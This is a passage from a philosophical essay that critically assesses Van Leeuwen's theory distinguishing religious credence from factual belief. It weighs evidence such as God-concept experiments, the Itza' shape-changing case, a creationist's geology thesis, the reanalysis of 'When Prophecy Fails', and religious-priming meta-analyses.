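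A third group of fifteen students first spent ten minutes answering questions about their own idea of God, such as whether he can be in two places at once. They were right about 47.3% of the statements about God, compared with 38.8% in the original group. The doctrine therefore somewhat influenced how people understood the stories when it was fresh in their minds. A defender of the two-attitude theory could say that the questions activated a religious credence, but would then have to admit that an active credence governs imagining to some extent.

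The wording of the stories may also have caused some of the errors. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, points out that in the story of the trapped boy, God responds before long "though" he was answering another prayer. The word "though" suggests that the other prayer was an obstacle, which makes sense only if God has to finish one task or travel some distance before starting another. On this view, the students gave God human limitations because they understood what the wording implied. In a later study, one student who was asked to retell the story seems to have been interpreting it, writing that it suggested God cannot listen to more than one prayer at a time and comparing him to Santa Claus.

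Westh also rejects the popular explanation that people use a simpler idea of God when they have to think fast. In later experiments, participants had the stories in front of them and took as long as they liked. The table gives accuracy on the statements about the main character as a percentage of accuracy on the basic facts, using Westh's figures.

| Main character | Preparation | Story available while answering? | Relative accuracy |
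|---|---|---|---|
| God | None | No | 45.1% |
| God | Questions about one's own idea of God | No | 54.9% |
| Uncomp | Description and quiz | No | 60.2% |
| Superman | None | Yes | 46.1% |
| God | Instruction to think of God as radically unlike a human | Yes | 55.9% |
| God | None | Yes | 62.2% |
| God | Rating statements about God's powers | Yes | 76.6% |
| Three invented beings with godlike powers | Written description | Yes | 92.4% |

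The last result is the best evidence against the explanation from wording. If the wording forced readers to think of the character as human, they should have made the same mistakes about the invented beings Mog, Beebo and Swek. Westh replies that these readers could consult a written description that ruled out the mistakes, whereas the people who rated statements about God had only answered questions. He proposes repeating the experiment without the suggestive wording, and expects errors to become less common but not disappear.

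Other research suggests that the result isn't only a product of these eight stories. Adults distinguish God's mind from human minds when asked directly, but much less in their implicit responses, and children's answers often resemble the adults' implicit ones. So an intuitive picture of God as humanlike probably persists alongside the doctrine. We still can't infer from this what attitude people have to the doctrine.

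Van Leeuwen weakens his own use of the experiment with a distinction he draws in *The Factual Belief Fallacy*, in reply to his critics. Levy attributes many of the differences between religious and everyday beliefs to how easily the mind handles an idea. Van Leeuwen answers that people can stop using a mental state either because its content is unintuitive or because they have left the relevant setting, and that these are separate phenomena. He grants that even professional scientists may fail to act on a factual belief when it conflicts with their intuitions.

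But a being who attends to every prayer at once is highly unintuitive. So by his own account, people could factually believe in such a being and still picture it helping one person at a time.

He also distinguishes an attitude's normal operation from errors in using it. An actress playing Lady Macbeth who gives her own name in a coffee shop makes no mistake, because imaginings normally stop guiding people offstage. The students, however, mistakenly remembered things that were not in the stories. Their answers look more like errors in using an idea than the normal operation of a special attitude. Better evidence for the theory would be a religious idea that is easy to reason with but people still don't use.

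### Eating pork among the Itza'

The anthropologist Scott Atran describes people who seem not to draw an obvious inference from something they say is true. The Itza', a Maya-speaking people, say that some humans turn into animals. But when they eat an animal, they don't worry that it might be a person. Atran jokes that they should suspect someone eating a pork chop of cannibalism. The inference isn't difficult, since a child who hears that a prince has become a frog can tell that the frog is a prince.

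Van Leeuwen argues that factual beliefs govern one another, so anyone who factually believed that humans turn into animals would also factually believe that some animals are human, and would worry that their meat might be human. The Itza' do not worry about this, so he concludes that their attitude to these transformations is a religious credence, which has no influence on their factual beliefs about what they are eating.

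However, the Itza' may well infer that some animals are human and still not worry about eating a particular pig, because they see no reason to think that it is one of them. Similarly, most people believe that some banknotes are forged but spend their change without examining it. If few humans transform, and only rarely, any particular pig is very unlikely to be human. Someone who has raised the pig from birth has even more reason not to worry. On this reading, the Itza' have an ordinary belief and draw the ordinary conclusion that the pig is safe to eat.

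Van Leeuwen could reply that eating a neighbour is far worse than accepting a forged banknote, and that people often take precautions against small chances of something terrible. This is reasonable, but the strength of the reply depends on what the Itza' say about who transforms, how often, and into which animals.

A more telling case would be an animal that appeared on the night a suspected shape-changer went missing. If a hunter thought of the connection but still ate the animal without hesitation, that would support the two-attitude theory. If he refused to eat it, the idea of transformation would have affected a factual judgement about the meat.

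### A creationist's thesis

Van Leeuwen's other example is Marcus Ross, a creationist who believes that the earth is less than 10,000 years old. The *New York Times* reported in February 2007 that Ross had earned a doctorate in geoscience at the University of Rhode Island. His dissertation was about the extinction 65 million years ago of mosasaurs, a group of marine reptiles. Van Leeuwen calls him a clear example of someone whose credences lack widespread governance. He argues that Ross could not have finished the dissertation if his religious credences had governed his scientific hypotheses.

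But a factual belief might not have stopped Ross either. A historian of astronomy who knows that the earth goes round the sun can calculate where Ptolemy's earth-centred system places Mars on a given night. She leaves her own belief out of the calculation because it contradicts the premise. If Ross took the standard dates as a premise for his thesis, he would have left out a factual belief in a young earth in the same way. He may have accepted those dates only for the thesis, much as Bratman's builder assumes high prices when he draws up a budget.

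Ross's expectations when he isn't working from that premise would be more informative. For instance, a bone less than 10,000 years old should still contain measurable radiocarbon. If he invested his own money in looking for radiocarbon in mosasaur bones, his belief in a young earth would be shaping his practical expectations. If he thought of this consequence but dismissed the search as a waste of money, the two-attitude reading would become more plausible.

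Other creationists pose the opposite problem, because they reject parts of geology on religious grounds. Their religious attitudes therefore appear to govern their beliefs about the world after all. Van Leeuwen answers that their denial that the earth is billions of years old is itself another religious credence, which they may feel compelled to form because geology threatens their identity.

This reply makes the claim about governance harder to test. When a religious idea doesn't affect someone's scientific conclusions, Van Leeuwen counts that as a lack of governance, and when it does, he classifies the conclusions as religious too. He avoids arguing in a circle by predicting that the creationist's denial will lack the other marks of factual belief, such as vulnerability to evidence.

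A test would be easier to interpret if the conclusion were about something ordinary. Suppose a mother believes that blessed water cannot carry disease and has to decide whether to boil it for her baby. If she doesn't boil it because she infers it is safe, her religious belief has supported a factual expectation about water. If she still professes the doctrine but boils the blessed water as carefully as any other, her belief probably hasn't supported that expectation.

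### Two maps

Van Leeuwen describes his overall view in terms of two maps. Philosophers often call beliefs the map by which we steer, but he thinks that people steer by several maps, and that factual beliefs are the one "by which we manage and extend other maps". When a child pretends that a couch is a spaceship, her factual map shows the couch's size and softness, so she can climb onto it. Her imaginative map shows a spaceship, so she pretends to steer. As in the muddy field, only the factual map stays in use when the game ends.

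The religious map lies over the factual map like a coloured transparency. It adds supernatural beings and marks familiar people, places and objects as holy or sinful. At communion, the factual map shows a wafer where the religious map shows the flesh of Jesus. Van Leeuwen thinks people easily overlook the difference between the maps because one lies so neatly over the other.

Van Leeuwen's claim that the factual map never switches off is about factual beliefs as a class, since he argues that every action depends on at least one of them. He supports this with Cheryl Townsend Gilkes's (1980) description of charismatic services in Black American churches, in which worshippers seem to lose control of their bodies to the Holy Spirit. However intense the service, Gilkes never saw anyone's "shouting" continue past the final hymn and the recessional. Van Leeuwen infers that the worshippers were keeping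 track of their surroundings all along.

That is probably right, but it doesn't show that the worshippers' religious attitude differs from factual belief. Mourners who weep during a funeral often compose themselves by the time they leave, though they still factually believe that the person has died. A worshipper could also factually believe that the Spirit comes during the service and leaves when it ends.

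A defender of the single-belief view can agree that factual beliefs about wafers and floors guide every act of worship, but deny that religious ideas belong on a separate map. She could draw a single map on which the wafer is bread in its appearance and the body of Christ in its underlying nature, which is close to Catholic doctrine. The two-map picture only illustrates a difference between religious and factual ideas, so Van Leeuwen needs evidence that they work differently, for instance that religious ideas don't support factual inferences.

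### What the priest said

Van Leeuwen acknowledges in a footnote that if factual beliefs govern the other attitudes, they should govern religious credences too. This is awkward for him because he also holds that believers elaborate on their credences in ways that no rational inference supports. He replies that factual beliefs do govern credences, because believers have factual beliefs about what a priest, shaman or guru said. He calls this an unusual form of governance but thinks it shows that factual belief is still fundamental. He later adds that a person must represent the fact that someone is a priest before she can rely on him as an authority.

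This reply needs one more step. An anthropologist and a worshipper who hear a priest say that the ancestors want meat will both factually believe that he said it. Only the worshipper comes to believe that the ancestors want meat, because she already accepts that what the priest teaches is true. If that acceptance is a religious credence, the case fits the definition of governance well, because her factual belief about what he said lets her infer a new credence from the one she already has.

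The inference then has the same form as a patient's inference from a doctor's advice. The patient trusts what the doctor says about medicine, hears her say that a drug is safe, and concludes that it is. So the form of the inference doesn't distinguish religious credence from factual belief. Any difference would have to lie in why people trust the priest and what they do with the conclusion.

It is harder to explain why other facts have so little influence. Van Leeuwen notes that people who slaughter an animal for the ancestors typically eat the meat themselves. If factual beliefs governed credences as they govern imaginings, this knowledge should affect what people think the ancestors receive. People might conclude that the ancestors consume only the smell, or get nothing.

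He could answer by comparing religion to fiction. People set aside facts that contradict a story's premise, and they apply more facts to realistic stories than to fantastical ones. Believers may be similarly selective about which facts they apply to their religion. But he gives no rule for this selection, and without one his theory doesn't predict whether knowing who ate the meat will change what someone believes about the ancestors.

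## How religious and factual beliefs respond to evidence

The third property Van Leeuwen attributes to factual belief is evidential vulnerability, meaning that it yields to contrary evidence. He argues that religious credence lacks this property or has much less of it.

### The missing bicycle

Van Leeuwen calls an attitude evidentially vulnerable if it is involuntarily prone to disappear when it conflicts with what the person perceives. For example, if you believe that your bicycle is in the garage, you stop believing it when you open the door and see that it isn't there. An attitude is also evidentially vulnerable if it tends to disappear when the person realises that it leads to a contradiction. Van Leeuwen adds this condition to cover mathematical beliefs, which nobody can check by looking.

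Suppose you also believed that Bryan wasn't using the bicycle. You haven't seen Bryan, but once you know that the garage is empty, this belief may disappear too, because it no longer fits with the other things you believe. The definition's second step covers such cases by counting an attitude as vulnerable if it tends to disappear when it contradicts, or doesn't cohere with, attitudes that are already vulnerable. This step can apply repeatedly. If you thought that Bryan was at home with a cold, that belief may disappear next. The definition therefore covers beliefs about people and events that the believer never observes, as well as beliefs about things in plain view. Attitudes that meet neither step of the definition don't count as vulnerable.

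A class of attitudes is vulnerable to evidence only if every attitude in it is. By that standard, a single religious credence that resists evidence would show that religious credence as a class is not vulnerable. This makes the claim about the class too easy to establish, so it is more useful to ask how religious attitudes usually respond to evidence.

Without the word "involuntarily", the definition would include attitudes that Van Leeuwen wants to exclude. A novelist who has imagined a bakery on a real street may learn that the street never had one. She can remove the bakery from her story or keep it. If she removes it, the evidence has changed what she imagines, but only because she chose to let it. You have no such choice about the bicycle. Van Leeuwen cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that people cannot believe things at will. If I could make myself believe something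 whether or not it was true, and knew that I had done so, I could hardly regard the result as a belief about how things are.

So we need to know both whether people change their minds after meeting evidence and whether they could have declined to, which is much harder to find out. A man who leaves his church after reading a book on geology may have found that he could no longer believe its teachings, or he may have decided to stop believing them. Van Leeuwen once asked a recent convert to Christianity why he had adopted his beliefs, and the man answered, "I wanted that as part of my life." This sounds like a choice, but he may have been explaining why he joined a church, and he may have joined because he already found its teachings credible.

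Van Leeuwen has two theoretical reasons for making vulnerability to evidence part of factual belief. The first is that it helps people survive. Someone who still believes there are no hyenas nearby after seeing fresh tracks may be killed. The second, which he takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, is that a belief can be about an object only if it responds to what the person perceives of that object. Both arguments work best for things close at hand. Holding on to a mistaken belief about Napoleon isn't dangerous, though Van Leeuwen counts beliefs about Napoleon as factual. Experiments are needed to find out whether people give up beliefs about remote things as readily as beliefs about hyenas.

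The definition also lets Van Leeuwen take a position in an older dispute about rationality. Davidson and Dennett held that a mind must be largely rational to have beliefs. For example, nobody believes that Chicago is north of Houston without being disposed to believe that Houston is south of Chicago. Stephen Stich and others replied that people are often irrational. Van Leeuwen answers that if there are two attitudes, the irrationality of religious belief is no evidence against the rationality of factual belief. He accepts that irrational influences on belief are real, since hundreds of psychological experiments have found them. He claims only that evidence also has a characteristic influence on factual belief.

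### Lion and Rhino

For experimental support, Van Leeuwen cites research on how children decide whom to trust. In a study by Kim and colleagues (2012), as he describes it, children aged three or five heard two characters name familiar objects such as a pencil, one correctly and the other incorrectly. Then one of the characters gave new names to unfamiliar objects. Two objects that looked different might both be called a "dax", while an object that looked like the first was called a "wug". The children could then draw conclusions about the objects from either their names or their appearance. They were more likely to go by the names if the speaker had been accurate earlier, and they went by appearance if the speaker had been inaccurate.

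Van Leeuwen sees both steps of his definition in this result. The children must have compared what each character said with what they themselves saw to notice who was wrong. They then let what the reliable speaker said override their other ideas, including ones based on how things looked.

The second point is more convincing than the first. If Rhino calls a pencil a shoe, a five-year-old probably never believes him, so she rejects a claim without giving up a belief. But the children also let a speaker's record affect their conclusions about objects they had never seen before. Kim and colleagues were not studying religion, however, so their experiment doesn't show whether people keep track of a prophet's mistakes as these children kept track of Rhino's.

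### Two predicted disasters

Failed prophecies provide a natural test of whether religious beliefs respond to evidence as factual beliefs do. Van Leeuwen compares them with the "Y2K problem". In 1999 many people factually believed that computer systems would malfunction on 1 January 2000 because of the way databases numbered dates. Almost nothing happened, and people gave up the belief. Some religious groups have predicted that Judgment Day would come on a particular date. Van Leeuwen writes that their beliefs often don't disappear when the day passes. He quotes the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who reports social psychologists' finding that a refuted prophecy "seemed to deepen commitment rather than shake it".

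*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the classic report of believers becoming more convinced after a prophecy failed. Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago area, believed that extraterrestrials had told her telepathically that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. No saucers came. Early on the morning of the 21st, Martin reported a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now sought it, and believed more firmly than before. Festinger used the case to introduce his theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel discomfort when their thoughts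 conflict and try to reduce the conflict.

Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues that this account is largely false. He draws on Festinger's newly unsealed papers, including the observers' notes, and on magazines from the period.

Kelly found that the group began recruiting before the flood was due, rather than when members spoke to the press after 21 December. Martin's most important follower, the physician Charles Laughead, had already published her prophecy in a magazine and announced a book of her teachings. Festinger and Schachter themselves described a "vigorous attempt to sell" the message to visiting teenage boys.

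The researchers also influenced what happened that night. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual figure, "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he pressed the others to admit that the prophecy had failed, and he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it. He then went outside, told Laughead that he was losing his faith, and asked for help. Laughead gave a speech about holding on. Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts had vanished. Martin brightened and wrote the message about God's mercy. Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, had invented a prophetic dream and performed fake automatic writing for a member of the group.

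Finally, Kelly argues that the belief did not last, noting that the original group dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Within two years she told a newspaper that nobody could know when a cataclysm would come. She later taught under the name Sister Thedra, and her followers compiled twenty-four volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the prediction or of the message that replaced it.

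Kelly concedes that members kept believing for some days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever recanted. All three leaders went on believing in messages from space. It is also debatable whether Martin recanted in the ordinary sense, because if she said that she had never really expected a physical rescue, she was changing her account of what she had believed without admitting that the belief was wrong. Laughead suggested to the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news report on Kelly's research, calls the reality "more nuanced than a simple admission of error". In the same report, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Kelly should have paid more attention to the leaders' belief in UFOs, which Gulyas says deepened after the prophecy failed.

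Kelly anticipates this objection and replies that only continued belief in Martin's own prophecy, or in her reinterpretation of it, would support Festinger. General belief in UFOs was common in the circles the leaders came from and didn't depend on her. Kelly's standard is reasonable for judging *When Prophecy Fails*, but evidential vulnerability, as Van Leeuwen defines it, also requires that someone who gives up one belief give up others that no longer fit. If the messages were wrong about the flood, that is a reason to distrust them, just as Rhino's mistakes were a reason to distrust Rhino. Yet Martin kept receiving messages and passing them on. The Laugheads reportedly waited for another saucer in May 1955, on the word of a different psychic.

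The case therefore no longer shows that refutation deepens commitment. Belief in the dated prediction faded fairly quickly, as did belief in the prediction about computers, but trust in the kind of source that had produced the dated prediction survived. This still gives Van Leeuwen some support, but much less than the original story did.

Laughead's speech to Riecken may be better evidence that religious credence and factual belief are different attitudes than anything in the official account. Laughead explained that he had given up nearly everything for the cause, and said, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". He was describing what he would lose by doubting, not a reason to think that a saucer was coming. People don't say that they can't afford to doubt that their bicycle is gone. However, Riecken had begged Laughead for reassurance, and Laughead was giving it. People also say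 such things about failing businesses and marriages.

Someone can still believe that the Y2K danger was real and that programmers averted it by repairing the systems in time. According to Martin's last message, the flood had likewise been coming, and the group's goodness prevented it. So a belief can survive a failed prediction without being immune to evidence. The important difference is that anyone who doubts the story about the programmers can look for records of the repairs, whereas nobody could check whether the group had given off light. A sharper test would be whether people abandon their explanation after it fails a check.

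### Do religious groups survive failed prophecies?

One small group that included several undercover psychologists is a poor basis for a general claim in either direction. Dawson (1999) reviewed seventeen further studies, covering at least twelve religious groups. He found the results mixed but concluded that Festinger and his colleagues were right to predict that many groups would survive. He thought the reasons were much more complicated than their book suggested.

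Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, disputes this. He argues that the literature suffers from survivorship bias, because groups that collapse soon after a prophecy fails leave little for scholars to study. Even among the published cases, he finds that the most common outcome is that the group ends. He also rechecked the cases in two influential reviews. J. Gordon Melton's 1985 review cited five groups as survivors. According to Kelly, two of the five fell apart immediately, one lost many of its members, and nobody can verify what became of another. Dawson's review listed a Canadian group that, according to his own source, no longer existed.

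Researchers who looked for increased recruitment generally didn't find it. Hardyck and Braden (1962) didn't see it in a Pentecostal group that had expected the apocalypse. Kelly also cites two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, by Zygmunt (1970) and Singelenberg (1989), in which failed predictions harmed recruitment.

This evidence bears only indirectly on Van Leeuwen's claim, because it mostly concerns groups and his claim is about attitudes. A group may break up while its members go on believing. Martin's followers faced police attention and ridicule, and a court took custody of the Laugheads' youngest daughter, so they had reasons to scatter whether or not they still believed. A group may also continue because its members are friends, after most of them have stopped expecting the predicted event. To test his claim, we would need a record of what individuals expected before and after the predicted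 date.

Kelly reports one pattern that does suggest how believers reason. Groups that base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better after it fails than groups that rely on a leader's personal revelations. An ordinary explanation is that followers of a preacher who calculated the date from scripture can conclude that he misread the text or made an arithmetic mistake, while followers of a woman who says she heard it directly from aliens have no calculation to blame. Similarly, an engineer might blame a wrong result on a misread gauge before questioning the laws of physics. The pattern doesn't require a special attitude, although it doesn't rule one out.

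Defenders of dissonance theory have answered the criticism of Festinger by pointing to more controlled studies. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column co-written by Cindy Harmon-Jones in response to a *New Yorker* article on the subject, argues that the original theory never predicted that a failed prophecy would always intensify belief or that the effect would last forever. It also cites an experiment by Batson (1975) in which Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as true later expressed stronger belief in his divinity.

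If that result is sound, it supports Van Leeuwen's view better than the flood case does. The participants apparently accepted evidence against a doctrine and then affirmed the doctrine more strongly, the opposite of what happens in the bicycle case. But someone who feels her faith is under attack may profess more than she believes, as Van Leeuwen warns in his comparison with the refrigerator light. To show that religion is special, the experiment would also need a comparison group of people who read equally good evidence against a cherished opinion about, say, their country or their children.

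### Leaving because the guru did wrong

Researchers can also ask former believers what changed their minds. Van Leeuwen cites Sauvayre (2011), who described the stages of leaving a cult. In 71% of cases, a conflict of values triggered the last stage of doubt before the person left. For instance, a member might conclude that the guru had behaved immorally. Van Leeuwen infers that these people had not held their beliefs because of evidence, since what they learned had no bearing on whether the beliefs were true. He contrasts them with someone who thinks a water cooler is full, sees that it is empty and changes her mind.

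The figure covers only the final stage. People may have met plenty of contrary evidence during earlier stages of doubt, and the guru's misconduct may have been the last of several reasons. The research also covers both leaving and disbelieving, and a member could leave a corrupt group while keeping much of its doctrine.

A guru's immorality is often evidence about his teaching. Most of what his followers believe about the spiritual world comes from him, so if he turns out to be a liar or a cheat, they have less reason to accept any of it. A patient who discovers that her doctor takes bribes from a drug company would reasonably doubt his prescriptions, even though she has learned nothing about the drugs themselves. And if the guru claimed to be free of selfish desire, his affairs or wealth directly contradict that claim.

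The finding would be stronger evidence if the misconduct had no connection with honesty or with what the guru taught about himself, and stronger still if the same members had earlier disregarded clear factual errors. Van Leeuwen's broader theory of special authority, which holds that such beliefs depend on a leader's prestige, needs separate evidence.

### Ancestors who did not return

Some religious ideas seem to give way when events contradict them. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse (1995) described a splinter group of the Pomio Kivung, a religious movement in Papua New Guinea. The group held frequent, elaborate rituals, believing that these would make their ancestors return. The ancestors did not return. The group disbanded, and its members went back to the mainstream religion.

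They appear to have made a prediction, tested it and accepted the result. Konrad Talmont-Kaminski makes a more general objection to Van Leeuwen, that rituals with worldly aims are testable. People perform rituals to bring rain, cure an illness or protect a boat. They can see whether the rain comes, and if they care about it, they have good reason to notice.

Van Leeuwen, who had discussed the Pomio Kivung case in 2014, offered two answers. The first is that members had practical reasons to stop, including hunger, so the evidence may not have ended the belief. This is fair, but hunger and evidence are hard to separate in this case. People who expect their ancestors to arrive soon can put up with hunger for a while, but it becomes a reason to give up once they stop expecting them.

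His second, more interesting answer is that even if the belief was vulnerable to evidence, the case shows why religious attitudes in general are not. Vulnerable ones tend to die out, as this one did, so the ones that remain are those that evidence doesn't remove.

A defender of the single-belief view can also use an argument from selection. Suppose that people have one attitude, belief, which always responds to evidence. Some religious ideas make predictions that anyone can check, and people abandon these ideas when the predictions fail. Other ideas, such as that the ancestors are watching or that God forgives, make no such predictions, and people keep them. After some generations, most surviving religious ideas will be ones that people can't test against evidence. Their content will then explain why they seem invulnerable, without any need for a second attitude.

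To distinguish the two explanations, we would have to see whether people keep testable religious ideas after a test. Rain rituals would be suitable if the community had said beforehand when the rain should come. Even then, a ritual that sometimes fails need not refute the belief behind it. Farmers who spray their crops and still lose some continue to believe in the spray, and when the crops survive, they have trouble telling whether it helped. A community that performs its rain ritual as the wet season approaches will see rain follow it in most years. An observer who knows the climate can see the flaw in this evidence, but the participants may be responding to it in good faith.

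### Factual beliefs that also resist evidence

The contrast would also fail if nonreligious beliefs survived strong contrary evidence. One large group of such beliefs is people's untaught expectations about how objects move, which are closely related to factual beliefs. Van Leeuwen's explanation is that the physical world shaped these expectations through natural selection over many generations, rather than through evidence within one person's life. Resistance to evidence is also different from choice, since a student who keeps expecting a ball dropped from a moving train to fall straight down hasn't decided to expect this.

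Scientists' theories raise a similar problem. When the physicist Andrei Linde heard of observations that seemed to confirm the inflationary theory of the universe, which he had helped develop, he remarked that "maybe I only believed it because it was so beautiful". Van Leeuwen takes this to suggest that Linde's attitude to his theory had not yet been factual belief. But we could just as naturally say that Linde believed it for a bad reason and admitted it.

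Festinger's team may be another example. A LessWrong commenter discussing Kelly's *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that, if Kelly is right, the psychologists did what they said Martin's followers had done: they promoted their theory vigorously after events went against it. The parallel holds only if the psychologists were sincere, and Kelly believes they misrepresented the case on purpose. If they were sincere, their belief was about a matter of fact, namely how a few dozen people had behaved.

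Van Leeuwen can answer each of these cases by denying that the attitude was factual belief, since vulnerability to evidence is part of how he defines the term. But then no stubborn belief could count against the claim that factual beliefs yield to evidence, because the claim would be true by definition.

Van Leeuwen also cites Pennycook and colleagues (2012), who proposed that people who are less inclined to notice conflicts in information, such as a conflict between a statistic and a stereotype, are more likely to profess religious views. He adds that much of the difference comes from inclination rather than ability, and infers that believers hold their religious credences in a frame of mind in which evidence isn't what matters. But these conflicts have nothing to do with religion, and people who generally overlook them may be slower to revise all sorts of beliefs, including religious ones.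 Like the other research on analytic thinking, this study compares different people, so it doesn't show that one person's religious credences respond to evidence differently from that person's factual beliefs.

Van Leeuwen can test whether resistance to evidence goes together with the other properties, as with the creationist's denials. Suppose a man insists, against everything his doctor tells him, that his drinking does him no harm. If he turns down life insurance as a waste of money and plans for a long retirement, his belief guides what he does in every setting and he reasons from it about other things. It then has two properties of factual belief but lacks the third, vulnerability to evidence. The theory allows for a few such cases. If they were as common as beliefs with all three properties, vulnerability to evidence would not help to pick out one kind of attitude.

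## What is distinctive of religious credence

Make-believe and hypothesis also lack the three marks of factual belief, so the absence of those marks would not be enough to show that religious attitudes are a distinct kind. Van Leeuwen therefore uses three positive marks to distinguish religious credence from make-believe and hypothesis: people feel that acting on it is virtuous, elaborate on it freely, and defer to special authorities about it.

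### Acting on a doctrine as a virtue

Suppose two women eat nothing between dawn and dusk, one to lose weight and the other to keep a religious fast. They behave alike, but the second thinks her fast is good because her religion guides it. Van Leeuwen calls this property perceived normative orientation. An attitude has it if and only if the person who holds the attitude thinks the actions it guides are virtuous because it guides them. This concerns how she sees her own conduct, which may not be good by anyone else's standards.

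Van Leeuwen borrows from the philosopher Charles Taylor the idea that religious people sense a "fullness", an activity or condition in which life is richer and more as it should be, and also something awful to keep away from. Credences guide people towards the fullness and away from what is awful. Some credences give people a character to imitate, as when late medieval Christians pictured moments of Christ's life to relive his virtues and suffering. Others shape rituals. People who slaughter an animal for the ancestors may also enjoy the meal and gain status from it, but Van Leeuwen claims that the sacrifice still comes with a sense of moving towards good or away from bad, which other ways of gaining status lack.

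This property separates religious credence from most play, but less clearly from factual belief. A child who pretends to kill a dragon with a stick doesn't usually think the game has made her a better person. But suppose a man visits his mother's grave every year because he promised her he would. He factually believes that he made the promise, and he thinks the visit is right because he is acting on that belief. If he had wandered into the cemetery by chance, he would see no merit in it. One could object that the promise itself, not his belief about it, makes the visit right. But a worshipper could equally say that God's command, not her credence about it, makes her fast right.

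Baumard and Boyer (2013) point out another problem, which is that some religions have little explicit morality. Van Leeuwen replies that he uses "normative" to mean something broader than "moral", but that it doesn't cover mere conventions such as etiquette or the rules of a game. In his view, religious people take themselves to be moving towards a higher good, or away from a more fearful bad, than ordinary actions can reach.

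Normative orientation is harder to define in the wider sense. Boyer and Liénard (2006) describe people who feel they must perform a certain ritual and that omitting it would be dangerous or improper. Someone who keeps a taboo because she expects to fall ill otherwise may feel safe rather than virtuous. If avoiding danger is enough for normative orientation, the belief that a berry is poisonous has it too, and if it isn't, some religious attitudes lack it.

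### Do religious reminders improve behaviour?

As evidence for normative orientation, Van Leeuwen quotes McKay and colleagues' (2011) summary of experiments on religious priming. In these experiments, researchers expose people to religious ideas, often without drawing attention to them, and observe what they do. The primed participants cheated less, took more charity pamphlets and were more likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. Van Leeuwen qualifies this evidence by citing Norenzayan and Shariff (2008), who suggest that religious people may mostly help members of their own group.

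Later work has made these effects much less certain. In *Religious Priming*, a meta-analysis published online in 2015, Azim Shariff and colleagues pooled 93 studies with 11,653 participants. They concluded that religious primes affect behaviour, including helpful behaviour, but not reliably among people who aren't religious. Michiel van Elk and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the data with two methods of correcting for publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. The effect disappeared under one method but remained under the other. They argued that only a large replication, with its methods registered in advance, could settle the matter. Gomes and McCullough (2015) ran a preregistered replication of one well-known experiment, in which people decide how much money to share with a stranger, and found no evidence that religious words made them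 more generous.

So the priming results are too weak to support much of the argument, and even if they were sound, they would be indirect evidence. We would expect less cheating from someone who takes herself to be acting rightly, but also from someone who factually believes that God punishes cheats, or who has just remembered that cheating is wrong. To find out whether people regard an action as virtuous because a doctrine guides it, researchers would have to ask how people judge the same action done from a different motive, as with the two women who fast.

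### Making up further details

In 1741 the preacher Jonathan Edwards told a New England congregation that God was angrier with many people then alive, doubtless including many of his listeners, than with many of those already in hell. Van Leeuwen is struck by how serious the passage is and how much of it seems improvised. It is consistent with the Bible, but he says nothing in the Bible entails it.

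Van Leeuwen argues that religious credence is susceptible to free elaboration. A class of attitudes is susceptible to free elaboration if and only if people imaginatively build on some members of the class to produce new ones, in ways that no deduction, induction or other rational inference can support. Factual beliefs don't develop this way. Van Leeuwen believes that there are raw almonds in his cupboard. This doesn't rule out cashews, and he can imagine them there, but he doesn't come to believe that the cupboard contains them too.

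Edwards is a weaker example than he seems. He said that God is angrier with many of the living than with many of the damned, not that God is angrier with the living in general. If God's anger grows with a person's wickedness, and some living people are worse than some who have already died, the comparison follows. Edwards's listeners presumably accepted both premises. The test in the definition is whether rational inference could support the conclusion, and here it could, even if the Bible does not entail it. Entailment would be too strict a test, because someone who sees a wet street and concludes that it has rained has a factual belief that the evidence supports but does not entail.

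Boyer's anthropological examples fit better. Religious specialists among the Kwaio of the Solomon Islands make up new details about the ancestors as they go along. Local Hindu practitioners in India invent deities that the official texts don't describe, and the features of Greek demons (*exotiká*) have changed over time. But these examples don't all show the same process. Ideas about demons can change over generations because people misremember and retell stories, as they do with rumours about real neighbours. A Kwaio villager who accepts a specialist's new detail is relying on testimony. Only the specialist has elaborated on anything, and we would need to know whether he holds what he has just made up in the same way as what he already held.

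Legare and Gelman (2008) observed something like elaboration in individuals. People in Sesotho-speaking communities in South Africa explained AIDS both biologically and by witchcraft. They gave biological explanations far more often, but contextual prompts brought out witchcraft explanations. Some people tried to reconcile the two, and the researchers suspected that these people were inventing their solutions during the interview. This is good evidence of improvisation, though a person may improvise an answer to an unexpected question without going on to believe it.

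Theologians seem to elaborate doctrine by rational argument. They reason, for instance, that a perfect being cannot change, since any change would be for the better or for the worse. Van Leeuwen's definition can accommodate them, because it requires only that people sometimes elaborate without rational support. He also accepts that most credences cohere to some extent with the believer's other credences. But churches have often condemned teachers for inventing doctrine. Believers who condemn such inventions treat unsupported additions as mistakes, much as Van Leeuwen would treat a factual belief formed without evidence.

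Free elaboration can at most help to separate religious credence from factual belief, not from make-believe, since Van Leeuwen says that imaginings obviously have it too. He thinks credence differs from imagining here because the new credences still seem to the believer to point towards the good.

### Pastors and computer consultants

Van Leeuwen distinguishes two kinds of authority. An evidential authority, such as a computer consultant, knows about some subject. A special authority, such as a priest, shaman or saint, has a revered character and an anointed role in the community. Van Leeuwen's example is that a church can dismiss its pastor for an extramarital affair, but a company is unlikely to dismiss a computer consultant for one. In many traditions people must see a special authority as morally upright, but in others exceptional wisdom may be enough.

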